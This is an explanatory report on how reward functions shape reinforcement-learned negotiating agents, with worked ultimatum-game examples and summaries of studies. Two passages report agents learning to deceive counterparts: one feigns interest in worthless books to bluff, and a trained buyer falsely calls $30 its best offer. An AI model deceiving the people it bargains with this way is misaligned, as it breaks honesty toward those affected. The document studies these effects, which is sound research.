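# Reward functions for trained negotiating agents: own share, relative score, joint surplus and fairness

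## The bargaining task, the candidate rewards and four measures of behaviour

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains with a person or another program on its owner's behalf, over a price or a division of goods. Many researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises the task many times and learns to raise the score that a formula, called the reward function, gives each outcome. The formula can reward the agent for its own gain, for doing better than the other side, for the two sides' combined gain, or for its own gain with a deduction for inequality. Each reward favours a different way of bargaining. Neural agents have grown from the small networks of 2017, which wrote short sentences about hats and balls, to the language models of 2026, which have billions of parameters. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar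 (2026) expect that such models may soon buy and sell for companies and their customers.

### Two standard tasks

Much of the research uses one of two games. In the first, two players divide a pool of items. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave each pair five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and each player a private list of values that made the whole pool worth 10 points. A hat might be worth seven points to one player and two to the other. The players exchanged messages in English, then separately entered the division they believed they had agreed on. If the entries conflicted, or if the players gave up, both scored zero.

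*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a dialogue in which Alice, a trained agent, and Bob, a model that imitates human players, divide two books, one hat and three balls. To Alice, each book is worth 1 point, the hat 2 and each ball 2. To Bob, the books are worth nothing, the hat 7 and each ball 1. Alice asks for the balls, the hat and one book, then settles for the balls and the hat. Bob accepts the two books, so Alice scores 8 and Bob scores 0.

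The other game is haggling over a single price. The buyer has a private maximum it will pay, and the seller has a private minimum it will accept. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, collected 6,682 such conversations between people, based on real Craigslist advertisements. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a version for language models with at most ten rounds. Their agents make binding offers through a separate command, because a program cannot easily tell an offer from a remark about market prices in free conversation. In about 35% of their scenarios, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the right result is no deal.

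Some newer tasks mix the two formats. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers to negotiate contracts of seven to ten terms. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, such as price, but they can trade on others, with each side giving up what it cares little about in return for what it values.

### Surplus, disagreement payoff and Pareto-optimal deals

The disagreement payoff is what each side gets if the talks end without a deal. It is zero in both standard games but often higher in real markets. For example, a seller who paid $30 for a lamp and can sell it to a neighbour for $34 has a disagreement payoff of $4.

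The surplus is the total gain both sides make from a deal compared with no deal. If a buyer will pay up to $50 and a seller will take $30 or more, the surplus is $20. A price of $35 gives $15 of it to the buyer and $5 to the seller. Any other price between $30 and $50 would change the split but not the total.

When the players divide items, the total score depends on the deal. Alice and Bob scored 8 points in total. If Bob had taken the hat and Alice the books, Alice would still have scored 8 and Bob would have scored 7, for a total of 15. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal gives one side more without giving the other side less. Their deal was not Pareto-optimal, because Bob could have scored 7 more points without Alice losing any. In price haggling, every price between the two limits is Pareto-optimal, because each dollar one side gains comes from the other. Dividing items can therefore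 show when agents close deals that waste value, which haggling over a single price cannot.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the agent conducts a whole negotiation, and the reward function then returns one number. The training program adjusts the agent's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring negotiations more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody labels individual sentences as good or bad moves. Lewis and colleagues compared each score with a running average of earlier scores, so an above-average result made the choices behind it more likely. They used about 4,000 simulated conversations, while Tabacof and Joglekar's longer training runs used about 13,000.

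A raw score is a poor measure of how well an agent bargained, since some scenarios offer far more to win than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, accounts for this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Bergemann and colleagues had their model negotiate each scenario eight times, with the same item and the same limits. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.3 and the adjusted scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the two better attempts and less likely to repeat the two worse ones.

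Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars, leaves the adjusted scores practically the same. So only the relative spacing between outcomes matters in reward design, including the gap between a poor deal and no deal. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used a simpler method in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They had a model play 500 games against itself, kept the dialogues with above-average reward, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle up to ten times.

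### The candidate rewards

Let x be the agent's own payoff and y the other side's. Three of the main rewards fit a single formula, x + w·y, where w is the prosocial weight. Liao and colleagues used this form with weights of 0, 1 and −1, and noted that a designer could choose any value in between. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly more general version with a separate weight on each payoff. The table applies the rewards to the deal Alice made and to the better deal she and Bob missed.

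| Reward | Formula | Alice's reward at 8 to 0 | Alice's reward at 8 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | x (w = 0) | 8 | 8 |
| Relative score, as a margin | x − y (w = −1) | 8 | 1 |
| Relative score, as a result | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 1 | 1 |
| Joint surplus | x + y (w = 1) | 8 | 15 |
| Own share with inequity aversion | x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0) | 2 | 7.25 |

*The last row uses α = β = 0.75.*

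An own-share reward gives Alice no reason to look for the deal that would have helped Bob, and a margin reward encourages her to avoid it. The joint-surplus reward for the missed deal is almost twice the reward for the deal she made.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the inequity-aversion formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often act less selfishly than standard theory predicts. The weight α sets the penalty for getting less than the other side, and β sets the penalty for getting more. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues adapted the formula to agents in multiplayer video games and loosely compared the two penalties to envy and guilt. Chawla and colleagues applied the formula to Deal or No Deal with both weights set to 0.75.

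No single value of w reproduces this reward, because the weight on the other side's payoff changes sign. The reward is (1 − β)x + βy while the agent is ahead, which makes the weight positive, and (1 + α)x − αy while it is behind, which makes the weight negative. An inequity-averse agent therefore has a reason to help a counterpart that is doing worse than it is and to hold back one that is doing better.

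### Four measures of behaviour

Demand level is the share of the surplus an agent asks for, usually in its opening offer. If b is the buyer's limit and s the seller's, a buyer who offers price p demands (b − p)/(b − s), and a seller who asks for p demands (p − s)/(b − s). When agents bargain over items, demand is usually measured against the most the agent could get for itself. Alice's opening request, for example, was worth 9 of her 10 points. Tabacof and Joglekar use a similar measure for contracts, computing what an opening proposal would score if the buyer accepted it unchanged.

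A conversation from He and colleagues shows the calculation for a price. A used television is listed at $275. The buyer opens at $150, the seller answers with $245, the buyer offers $225 with delivery, and the seller agrees. The researchers set the buyer's limit at the listing price and the seller's at 70% of it, or $192.50, so the surplus is $82.50. The buyer's opening demand is $125, or 152% of the surplus. A demand above 100% means the seller would lose money by accepting.

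Concession speed is how much an agent lowers its demand per round. The television seller starts from a demand of 100% at the listing price, drops to 64% at $245 and ends at 39% at $225, a concession of 36 percentage points and then 24. Researchers measure concessions differently. Bergemann and colleagues divide each concession by what the agent still had left to give. By that formula the same seller conceded 36% and then 38%, a nearly steady pace, although its concessions shrank in percentage points. Cao and colleagues report only the total drop from the opening proposal to the final payoff. Measures of opening offers also vary. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the buyer's first offer by its budget, which gives 0.55 for the television, so a lower number means a tougher opening. Figures from different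 papers can be compared only after converting them to the same scale.

Breakdown rate is the share of negotiations that end without a deal although a deal would have benefited both sides. It excludes scenarios with no surplus, where walking away is correct. For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds of scenario separately in *TERMS-Bench*, a test suite for negotiating language models. The rate also depends on the rules of the game. Chawla and colleagues count a dialogue as failed once it reaches 20 messages, and in Deal or No Deal a simple misunderstanding about who gets the hat counts as a failure. A high breakdown rate is evidence of hard bargaining only if the agents can already play the game. The untrained model in the study by Liao and colleagues reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 6.8% of games, largely because it could not submit matching proposals.

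Exploitability is the drop in an agent's payoff when its counterpart takes advantage of its behaviour. Measuring it requires two sets of transcripts from the same scenarios, one with an ordinary counterpart and one with an exploiting counterpart. If the agent averages 50% of the surplus in the first set and 30% in the second, with failed talks counted as zero, its exploitability is 20 percentage points. The exploiting counterpart can be a fixed program, such as the adversarial type in *TERMS-Bench*, which bargains hard and uses pressuring language. The result is a lower bound, because a cleverer counterpart might take more.

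### The training reward, the owner's payoff and the counterpart

The reward shapes the agent's behaviour and need not equal what the owner wants. Chawla and colleagues trained some agents on the inequity-averse formula but judged all of them by the plain points they and their human partners scored. Practical rewards also contain terms unrelated to the deal. In the formula of Bergemann and colleagues, up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points come from well-formed commands and consistent offers, and at most 1 comes from the agent's share of the surplus. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) sets a seller's reward to a capped fraction of the gap between its cost and the list price, so money beyond the cap adds to the owner's profit but not to the reward. Even an uncapped share of the surplus differs from profit, because winning half of $10 earns the same reward as winning half of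 $1,000.

Owners may also care about more than money. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) argues that measures based on profit alone miss how much a buyer wants the item. A higher deal rate also doesn't guarantee a higher profit. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the disagreement payoff is zero, an agent's average payoff equals its rate of agreement times its average payoff in the deals it makes, and the two factors can move in opposite directions. In *PrefBench* (2026), a test of language models as sellers, a change of instructions raised one model's deal rate from 99.0% to 99.9% but lowered its average profit from $6,749 to $4,143.

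All of these measures except the opening demand depend on the counterpart. Any agent looks skilful against a counterpart that concedes easily, and any agent's breakdown rate rises against a stubborn one. The reinforcement-learning agent of Lewis and colleagues averaged 7.1 points against a model that imitated people and 4.3 against actual people. Many studies test an agent in self-play, against a copy of itself or the partner it trained with. Cross-play, which tests it against agents it did not train with, is more demanding, but its averages can also mislead. Tabacof and Joglekar tested their sellers against two unfamiliar buyers, and most of one small seller's improvement came against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners. Reports of demand levels, breakdown rates or payoffs should therefore name the counterpart.

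## How each reward changes the best demand and the lowest acceptable offer

A negotiating agent has to decide what to ask for and what to accept. Economists study both decisions in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If the players care only about their own money, the responder should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

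People play differently in experiments, where proposers offer 40% to 50% on average and responders refuse nearly all offers well below 20% (Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). In 2004 Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Even a proposer who wants only money therefore has to weigh a larger share against the risk of getting nothing. Given how often people refuse, Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at either about 40% or an even split. A different reward changes the value of each outcome, and so the best offer.

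### The best demand in a ten-coin example

In this hypothetical example, an agent and a counterpart divide ten coins. The agent makes one demand, and if the counterpart refuses it, both get nothing. Each entry in the table is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the reward for the deal, because the reward for no deal is 0 under every reward function here. The best demand for each reward function is in bold.

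| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Own share | Margin | Win or loss | w = 0.5 | Inequity aversion (α = β = 0.75) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | **10.00** |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 | −1.98 | −0.99 | 6.93 | 2.48 | 9.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **7.13** | **4.75** | 9.50 |
| 6 | 0.85 | **5.10** | 1.70 | **0.85** | 6.80 | 3.83 | 8.50 |
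| 7 | 0.70 | 4.90 | **2.80** | 0.70 | 5.95 | 2.80 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 1.58 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

An own-share agent should demand 6 coins. Negotiations break down 15% of the time at that demand, so its expected reward is 6 × 0.85 = 5.10, compared with 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for a demand of 5 and 7 × 0.70 = 4.90 for a demand of 7.

A margin agent should demand 7, which raises the breakdown rate to 30%. A deal at 7 to 3 gives it a reward of 4, so the expected reward is 4 × 0.70 = 2.80. Each extra coin in a deal adds 2 to its reward, because the agent gains the coin and the counterpart loses it. The agent also loses a reward of only 2 when a 6-to-4 deal falls through, whereas an own-share agent loses 6. Raising the demand from 6 to 7 lowers the agent's average take only from 5.10 coins to 4.90, but it lowers the counterpart's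 from 3.40 to 2.10.

With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the best demand is 6 coins. A 6 to 4 deal earns the same reward as a 9 to 1 deal, so the agent should ask for the smallest winning share. The own-share agent's best demand is also 6, but only because there are so few coins. With 100 coins, 51 would be enough to win, and asking for more would only add risk.

A prosocial weight of 0.5 makes 5 the best demand. That deal is worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, or 7.13 after allowing for a 5% breakdown rate. The total is always ten coins, so the reward x + w·y equals (1 − w)x + 10w. The second term is the same for every deal, so the weight works like a bonus for reaching agreement. At w = 0.5, the agent should bargain as an own-share agent would if every deal came with ten extra coins, and at w = −1, the margin reward, as if every deal cost it five coins.

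Small changes in the weight may have no effect. On this acceptance curve, the best demand is 6 for weights between about −0.15 and 0.26. It falls to 5 for weights up to about 0.66, to 4 up to about 0.91, and to 3 above that.

For a joint-surplus agent, every deal is worth 10, so only the chance of agreement matters. It should demand 3, which the counterpart always accepts. A demand of 0 would do equally well if the counterpart always accepted that too.

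The inequity-averse agent's best demand is 5, with a 5% breakdown rate. A 6-to-4 deal leaves it two coins ahead, so a penalty of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 reduces its reward from 6 to 4.5. An even split carries no penalty and gives a reward of 5.

### What alpha and beta mean

The inequity-aversion formula subtracts α from the agent's reward for each coin it is behind and β for each coin it is ahead. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that it is no larger than α, since people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

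If an agent that is ahead gives one coin to the other side, it loses a coin but the gap shrinks by two, so its reward changes by −1 + 2β. At β = 0.5 the agent is indifferent between keeping the coin and giving it away. Above 0.5 it gains by giving coins away until the shares are equal. With β = 0.75, for example, moving from 6–4 to 5–5 raises the reward from 4.5 to 5. At β = 1, an agent that is ahead would lose nothing by destroying one of its own coins, which is why Fehr and Schmidt kept β below that value.

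A smaller β can also make an even split the best demand if asking for more raises the risk of refusal. In the ten-coin example, a demand of 6 is worth 0.85 × (6 − 2β), which is less than the 4.75 from an even split once β exceeds about 0.21. Between 0.21 and 0.5, the agent should ask for 5 only because of that added risk. Above 0.5, it should ask for 5 even if the counterpart would accept anything.

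Fehr and Schmidt made a similar calculation with a population of responders chosen to fit the ultimatum experiments. Of these responders, 30% accept any positive offer, 30% require at least a quarter, 30% at least a third and 10% at least four-ninths. A selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which 10% of responders refuse. If β is between 0.235 and 0.5, the best offer rises to four-ninths, which everyone accepts. If β is above 0.5, the best offer is half.

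The weights of 0.75 that Chawla and colleagues used for their fair agent are higher than the averages for people. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. α exceeded β in only about 40% of the studies' paired estimates, so the assumption that being behind matters more than being ahead has mixed support. A person with the average β would not give coins away merely to equalise, because that β is below 0.5.

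The linear penalty also makes a proposer who faces no risk of refusal keep everything if β is below 0.5 and split evenly if it is above. But in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, where the recipient could not refuse, about 60% of participants gave more than nothing but less than half. A penalty that grows faster than the gap would make such intermediate gifts optimal.

Changing the signs of the weights produces other rewards. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, the formula equals half the joint surplus. Chawla and colleagues list, but did not train, an "envious" version with α = 0 and β = −1, which adds the agent's lead to its payoff. In the ten-coin example, its best demand is 7, the same as a margin agent's. As a responder, it should accept any positive offer, because an α of 0 does not penalize being behind.

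### The lowest acceptable offer

Now suppose the counterpart makes a final offer of s coins and keeps 10 − s. The agent should accept if its reward for the deal is higher than the 0 it gets for no deal.

- **Own share:** the deal is worth s, so the agent should accept anything above 0.
- **Joint surplus:** the deal is worth s + (10 − s) = 10, so the agent should accept anything at all, including 0.
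- **Margin:** the deal is worth s − (10 − s) = 2s − 10, so the agent should refuse anything below 5.
- **Win or loss:** an offer below 5 is a loss, so the agent should refuse it if no deal counts as a draw.
- **Inequity aversion:** an offer below 5 is worth s − α(10 − 2s), which is negative when s is less than 10α/(1 + 2α).

The inequity-averse threshold is α/(1 + 2α) of the surplus. At α = 0.75 it is 0.75/2.5 = 0.3, or 3 of the 10 coins. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, the same as no deal, while an offer of 4 is worth 2.5. The threshold rises with α, quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 20% of the surplus at α = 1/3, 33% at α = 1 and 44% at α = 4, and it approaches half without reaching it. The average α that Nunnari and Pozzi found for people gives a threshold of about 24%.

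The threshold also implies how much an agent should give up to reduce its counterpart's lead. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a player who is behind would give up one dollar if that cost the counterpart at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is about $2.33 at α = 0.75. An agent with that α should refuse an offer of 2 coins, because refusing costs the counterpart 8, or 4 for each coin the agent gives up. It should accept 4 coins, because refusing would cost the counterpart only 6, or 1.5 for each coin.

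β has no effect on these refusals. An agent with β below 1 should also accept any offer above half, because refusing would remove its lead only by destroying all ten coins. Even at β = 0.75, an offer of 9 coins is worth 9 − 0.75 × 8 = 3.

Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate an existing agent's parameters from its behaviour. A responder that refuses offers below a fraction t of the surplus behaves as if α = t/(1 − 2t). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α from language models' acceptance thresholds in the ultimatum game, and β from their average offers as proposers. These estimates describe behaviour and do not establish that a model has learned the formula. People's refusals, for example, depend on more than the final shares. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment in which responders had higher thresholds when the proposer chose the offer than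 when a random device did. An agent trained on their formula earns the same reward for a given split in both cases.

Two agents with relative-score rewards can agree only on an exact tie, because each accepts a deal only if its own payoff is at least as high as the other's. This also holds when they divide items they value differently, so they could agree to a 7–7 deal but not to a 9–8 deal that gives both of them more. Where no tie exists, as with nine indivisible coins, they should never agree. A tie gives each agent a reward of 0, the same as no deal, so neither has an incentive to look for one.

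### When to hold out for a better offer

Most negotiations last several rounds, so an agent can refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. Suppose the counterpart offers 4 coins. If the agent waits one round, the counterpart offers 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value Chawla and colleagues used in training, a reward in the next round is worth 95% of the same reward now. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 times the reward for a 5–5 deal.

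| Reward | Value of accepting 4 coins now | Value of waiting for 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 4 | 3.8 | Accept |
| Joint surplus | 10 | 7.6 | Accept |
| Margin | −2 | 0 | Hold out |
| Win or loss | −1 | 0 | Hold out |
| Inequity aversion (α = β = 0.75) | 2.5 | 3.8 | Hold out |

The own-share agent should wait only if the chance of the better offer is above about 84%. The joint-surplus agent has no reason to wait, since a fifth coin would add nothing to its reward and the counterpart might leave. Both agents should concede faster than the other three.

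The margin and win-or-loss agents should refuse 4 coins even if no better offer will come, because a loss is worse than no deal. Discounting makes them more patient. If a margin agent will lose by 2 coins either way, delaying the loss by a round reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.9.

The inequity-averse agent is different because it should accept 4 coins as a final offer. It holds out here because moving from 4 coins to 5 raises its reward from 2.5 to 5, while the own-share agent's reward rises by only 1. It should wait whenever the chance of the better offer is above about 53%. A fairness reward can therefore produce a modest opening demand along with slow concessions and a higher risk of breakdown when the agent is behind.

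In this example the agent knows the chance of a better offer. Game theorists usually derive the value of waiting by working backwards from the last round. Güth and Kocher describe a two-round experiment in which the second player could refuse the first offer and then propose a division of a pool a quarter as large. With ten coins at the start, a selfish second player could expect almost 2.5 coins from waiting, so the first player should offer about that much. In other experiments the second pool was one-tenth or nine-tenths the size of the first, and theory predicted that one side would end up with a tenth of the original sum, but no pair agreed on such a division. A study that tracked which information participants looked up found that they made early offers without checking the size of the later pools. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not have to work backwards either, because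 it can learn from its training partners how often waiting leads to a better deal.

### How the results depend on the counterpart

The fixed acceptance curve matters more than any other assumption in the example. If the counterpart accepted every demand up to 9, the own-share, margin and w = 0.5 agents should all demand 9. An inequity-averse agent with β = 0.75 should still demand 5. One with the average human β of 0.331 should demand 9, because the deal would be worth 9 − 0.331 × 8 = 6.35 to it, more than the 5 from an even split. It demands 5 in the original example because higher demands are more likely to be refused.

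A trained agent learns the acceptance curve of its training partner. When Chawla and colleagues replaced a training partner that imitated people with an uncompromising one, a selfish agent's talks with people failed about half as often, even though the reward was own share in both cases.

If the counterpart is also learning, the curve moves during training. A responder rewarded for its own share gains by accepting every positive offer, and as it learns to do so, the proposer can demand more. But the two sides do not learn equally fast. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives the example of a responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10. The responder loses only 1 euro, while the proposer loses the 8 euros it could have kept if the responder would have accepted 2. The proposer therefore has much more to gain from raising its offer than the responder has from accepting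 the low one.

This difference may explain why learning does not always reach the selfish outcome. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, tracked three games with similar theoretical predictions and found that play approached the prediction in two of them but not in the ultimatum game. Proposers can stop making low offers before responders have learned to accept them, and responders then get no more practice. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, argued that responders' choices are noisier because their mistakes lose them little, and that learning can therefore settle on more equal divisions. Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute this result mainly to the way the model draws new strategies at random from the whole range of possible offers, which pulls the average towards half. When they let strategies change only in small steps, the results changed.

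Repeated play can also make own-share agents fairer. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of learning agents that take turns as proposer and responder. Agents that give more weight to past experience and future rewards generally divide the money more equally.

Refusing low offers can also be profitable when the counterpart adapts to the agent. Suppose a selfish counterpart knows the agent's reward and makes the smallest whole-coin offer that the agent prefers to no deal. That offer is 0 coins to a joint-surplus agent, 1 to an own-share agent, 4 to an inequity-averse agent with α = 0.75, and 6 to a margin agent. An owner who wants only coins would then do better with a margin agent than with an own-share agent. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that this works only if proposers can find out the lowest offer the agent will accept.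 *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) finds that populations of bargainers whose opponents can observe their toughness settle on a moderate degree of it. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) analyses a model in which both sides choose their toughness at the same time and greater toughness always increases the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, whereas the own-share agent facing the fixed curve demands 6 coins out of 10.

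The ten-coin example also assumes that the agent knows both payoffs and that their total is fixed. In real tasks, the other side's values are usually private. The training program can still compute a margin or an inequality penalty, but the agent has to guess from the conversation whether it is ahead. When the players value items differently, a joint-surplus agent should no longer be indifferent between divisions, because the total depends on who gets what.

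The thresholds apply to two parties, either of whom can stop the deal. Competition can remove the effect of inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who accepts the best offer or none. They prove that at least two proposers will offer the whole surplus, whatever their α and β. A proposer who offers less cannot prevent an unequal result, because a rival will make the deal instead. In experiments with nine proposers in four countries, offers reached the whole surplus after five or six rounds. When several sellers compete for the same buyer, a seller agent trained to be fair could therefore cut its price as far as a selfish one.

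## Rewarding the agent's own share

An agent rewarded for its own share learns how much it can demand and how slowly it can concede from the way its training partner responds. The same reward can therefore produce a hard bargainer or a soft one.

### Training against an imitation of people

Lewis and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate the 5,808 human conversations they had collected. They then had two copies of it negotiate with each other. One copy learned by reinforcement, with its own points, from 0 to 10, as the reward. The other stood in for a human partner and stayed fixed, because the messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned. For the same reason, the researchers returned the learning copy to imitation training after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

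They also tested a planning method that needs no further training. For each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five possible endings to the negotiation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score for itself.

| Agent | Points against the imitation partner | Agreement | Points against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
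| Own-share training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Own-share training and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

*Failed talks count as zero points.*

The trained agent bargained harder than the untrained one. Against the imitation partner, it won more points and reached agreement slightly more often. Against people, it won only slightly more per deal (6.4 points compared with 6.2) and closed fewer deals, so its average over all conversations was lower. The agent that combined training with planning won 8.0 points per deal with people but failed to agree in more than 40% of conversations. People often preferred zero points to giving in. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation partner than on people.

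The partner was compliant because of its training data. About 80% of the human conversations ended in a deal, so a network that imitates them tends to agree even to bad terms, as Chawla and colleagues point out. Such a partner has a nearly flat acceptance curve, so demanding an extra point barely lowers the agent's chance of a deal. The agent also gets little practice at noticing that a partner is about to leave, or at making the concession that would keep it talking.

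Some agents also learned to bluff. In one conversation with a person, the agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each. It offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four worthless books. When the person objected, it gave up the books, kept both hats and scored 10 out of 10. The reward depended only on points, but feigning interest in the books was a way to raise the agent's score.

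### Four phases in the training of a buyer

Liu and colleagues applied an own-share reward to a much larger model in April 2026. Their buyer and seller both started from Qwen3-30B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, and only the buyer learned. The two haggled over Amazon products for at most six rounds. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the buyer's reward for a deal was

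R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When the budget is above the cost, this reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. It is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it pays its whole budget. When the cost is above the budget, any deal the seller can accept gives the buyer a negative reward, which the researchers capped at −1. The buyer earned 0 if the talks ended without a deal. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the message format, the program stopped the talks and gave it −1.

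Each training iteration consisted of 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. The buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

- **Iterations 0 to 12:** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Lower openings led to lower prices and higher rewards, so its first offers fell steeply.
- **Iterations 12 to 20:** The first offers became so low that the seller kept refusing. Talks grew longer and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The average reward levelled off, because the zeros from failed talks cancelled the gains from a few very cheap deals.
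- **Iterations 20 to 30:** The buyer raised its first offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered.
- **Iterations 30 to 60:** The first offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

GRPO's group comparison can explain the recovery. Once most of the eight attempts at a product end with zero reward, even a modest deal scores well above the group's average, so training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

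*Learning to Sell* (2026) found a similar dip when training an agent to sell several products. The share of items sold fell until about step 20 and later recovered, while the average reward rose from −0.33 to 0.41 over the whole run.

In negotiations over a bottle of cologne, the trained buyer bargained much harder than the untrained one. The list price was $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the surplus was $32.76. The untrained buyer opened at $50, demanding 18% of the surplus. It then offered $56, told the seller that this was its maximum, and kept none of the surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10, demanding 140% of the surplus. It moved to $25 and then to $30, which it called its best offer although it could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted, leaving the buyer with 79% of the surplus.

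Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. Their transcripts show more forceful language, but they did not test whether the buyer would get the same prices without it. The buyer may instead have learned how low an offer this particular seller would eventually accept.

### The trained buyer against other sellers

On 128 products held out from training, the trained buyer closed 92.0% of deals with the familiar seller and took 84% of the surplus in each. Before training, it closed 73.4% of deals and took 24% of the surplus. In the buyer's role, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model at the time, closed almost as many deals as the trained buyer but took only 44% of the surplus.

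The researchers then varied the seller. In one test they used GPT-5.4, and in three others they instructed the original seller model to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer.

| Seller | Trained buyer: deals | Trained buyer: average reward | Same model before training: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 92.0% | 0.77 | 73.4% | 91.8% | 0.40 |
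| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.41 | 60.5% | 91.4% | 0.18 |
| Begging | 76.6% | 0.70 | 59.4% | 89.3% | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.50 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.12 | 0.8% | 6.6% | 0.03 |

*The GPT-5.4 buyer used its high-reasoning setting. Its rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 0.13 and 0.00.*

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's talks failed in 25% of cases, compared with about 9% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The trained buyer still earned more than twice as much on average.

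The paper gives 0.408 both for the trained buyer's average reward in this test and for its share of the surplus per deal. The two figures cannot both be right if a quarter of the talks earned nothing, because the average reward would then be about 0.31. The appendix repeats the two equal values, with identical standard errors. It also shows that for nearly every buyer in this test, the reward is close to the listed share minus the rate of budget violations, each of which lowers the reward by 1 point. This fits a share averaged over all talks, with failures counted as zero. If so, the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus on average in the deals it closed (0.408 / 0.75), and the GPT-5.4 buyer took about 20%.

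Training appears to have raised the deal rate against every seller, but much of this increase came from learning to stay within budget. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the untrained buyer reached a deal in 60.5% of talks. In another 32.4%, it offered more than its budget, which ended the negotiation, and only about 7% failed for other reasons. The trained buyer never went over budget in this test, but failures for other reasons rose to a quarter of talks.

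The results against hostile sellers are more favourable to the trained buyer. It closed 40% of deals with the unyielding seller, while the GPT-5.4 buyer closed under 7%. A buyer that makes low offers and keeps bargaining can therefore sometimes reach agreements that a more accommodating buyer cannot. But the trained buyer's average reward was 0.65 lower than against the training seller, while GPT-5.4's was 0.37 lower. By this measure the trained buyer was more exploitable, although it earned more against every seller.

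### A seller with several buyers

In July 2026 members of the same group reversed the roles. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a seller based on the same 30B model has one item and three possible buyers. It can send seven messages in total, with at most three to any one buyer, and the buyers cannot see one another's conversations. One buyer's budget is low, one's is medium and one's is at or above the list price, but the seller does not know which is which. All three buyers are copies of the trained buyer from the April paper, and they must open at 25% to 30% of the list price.

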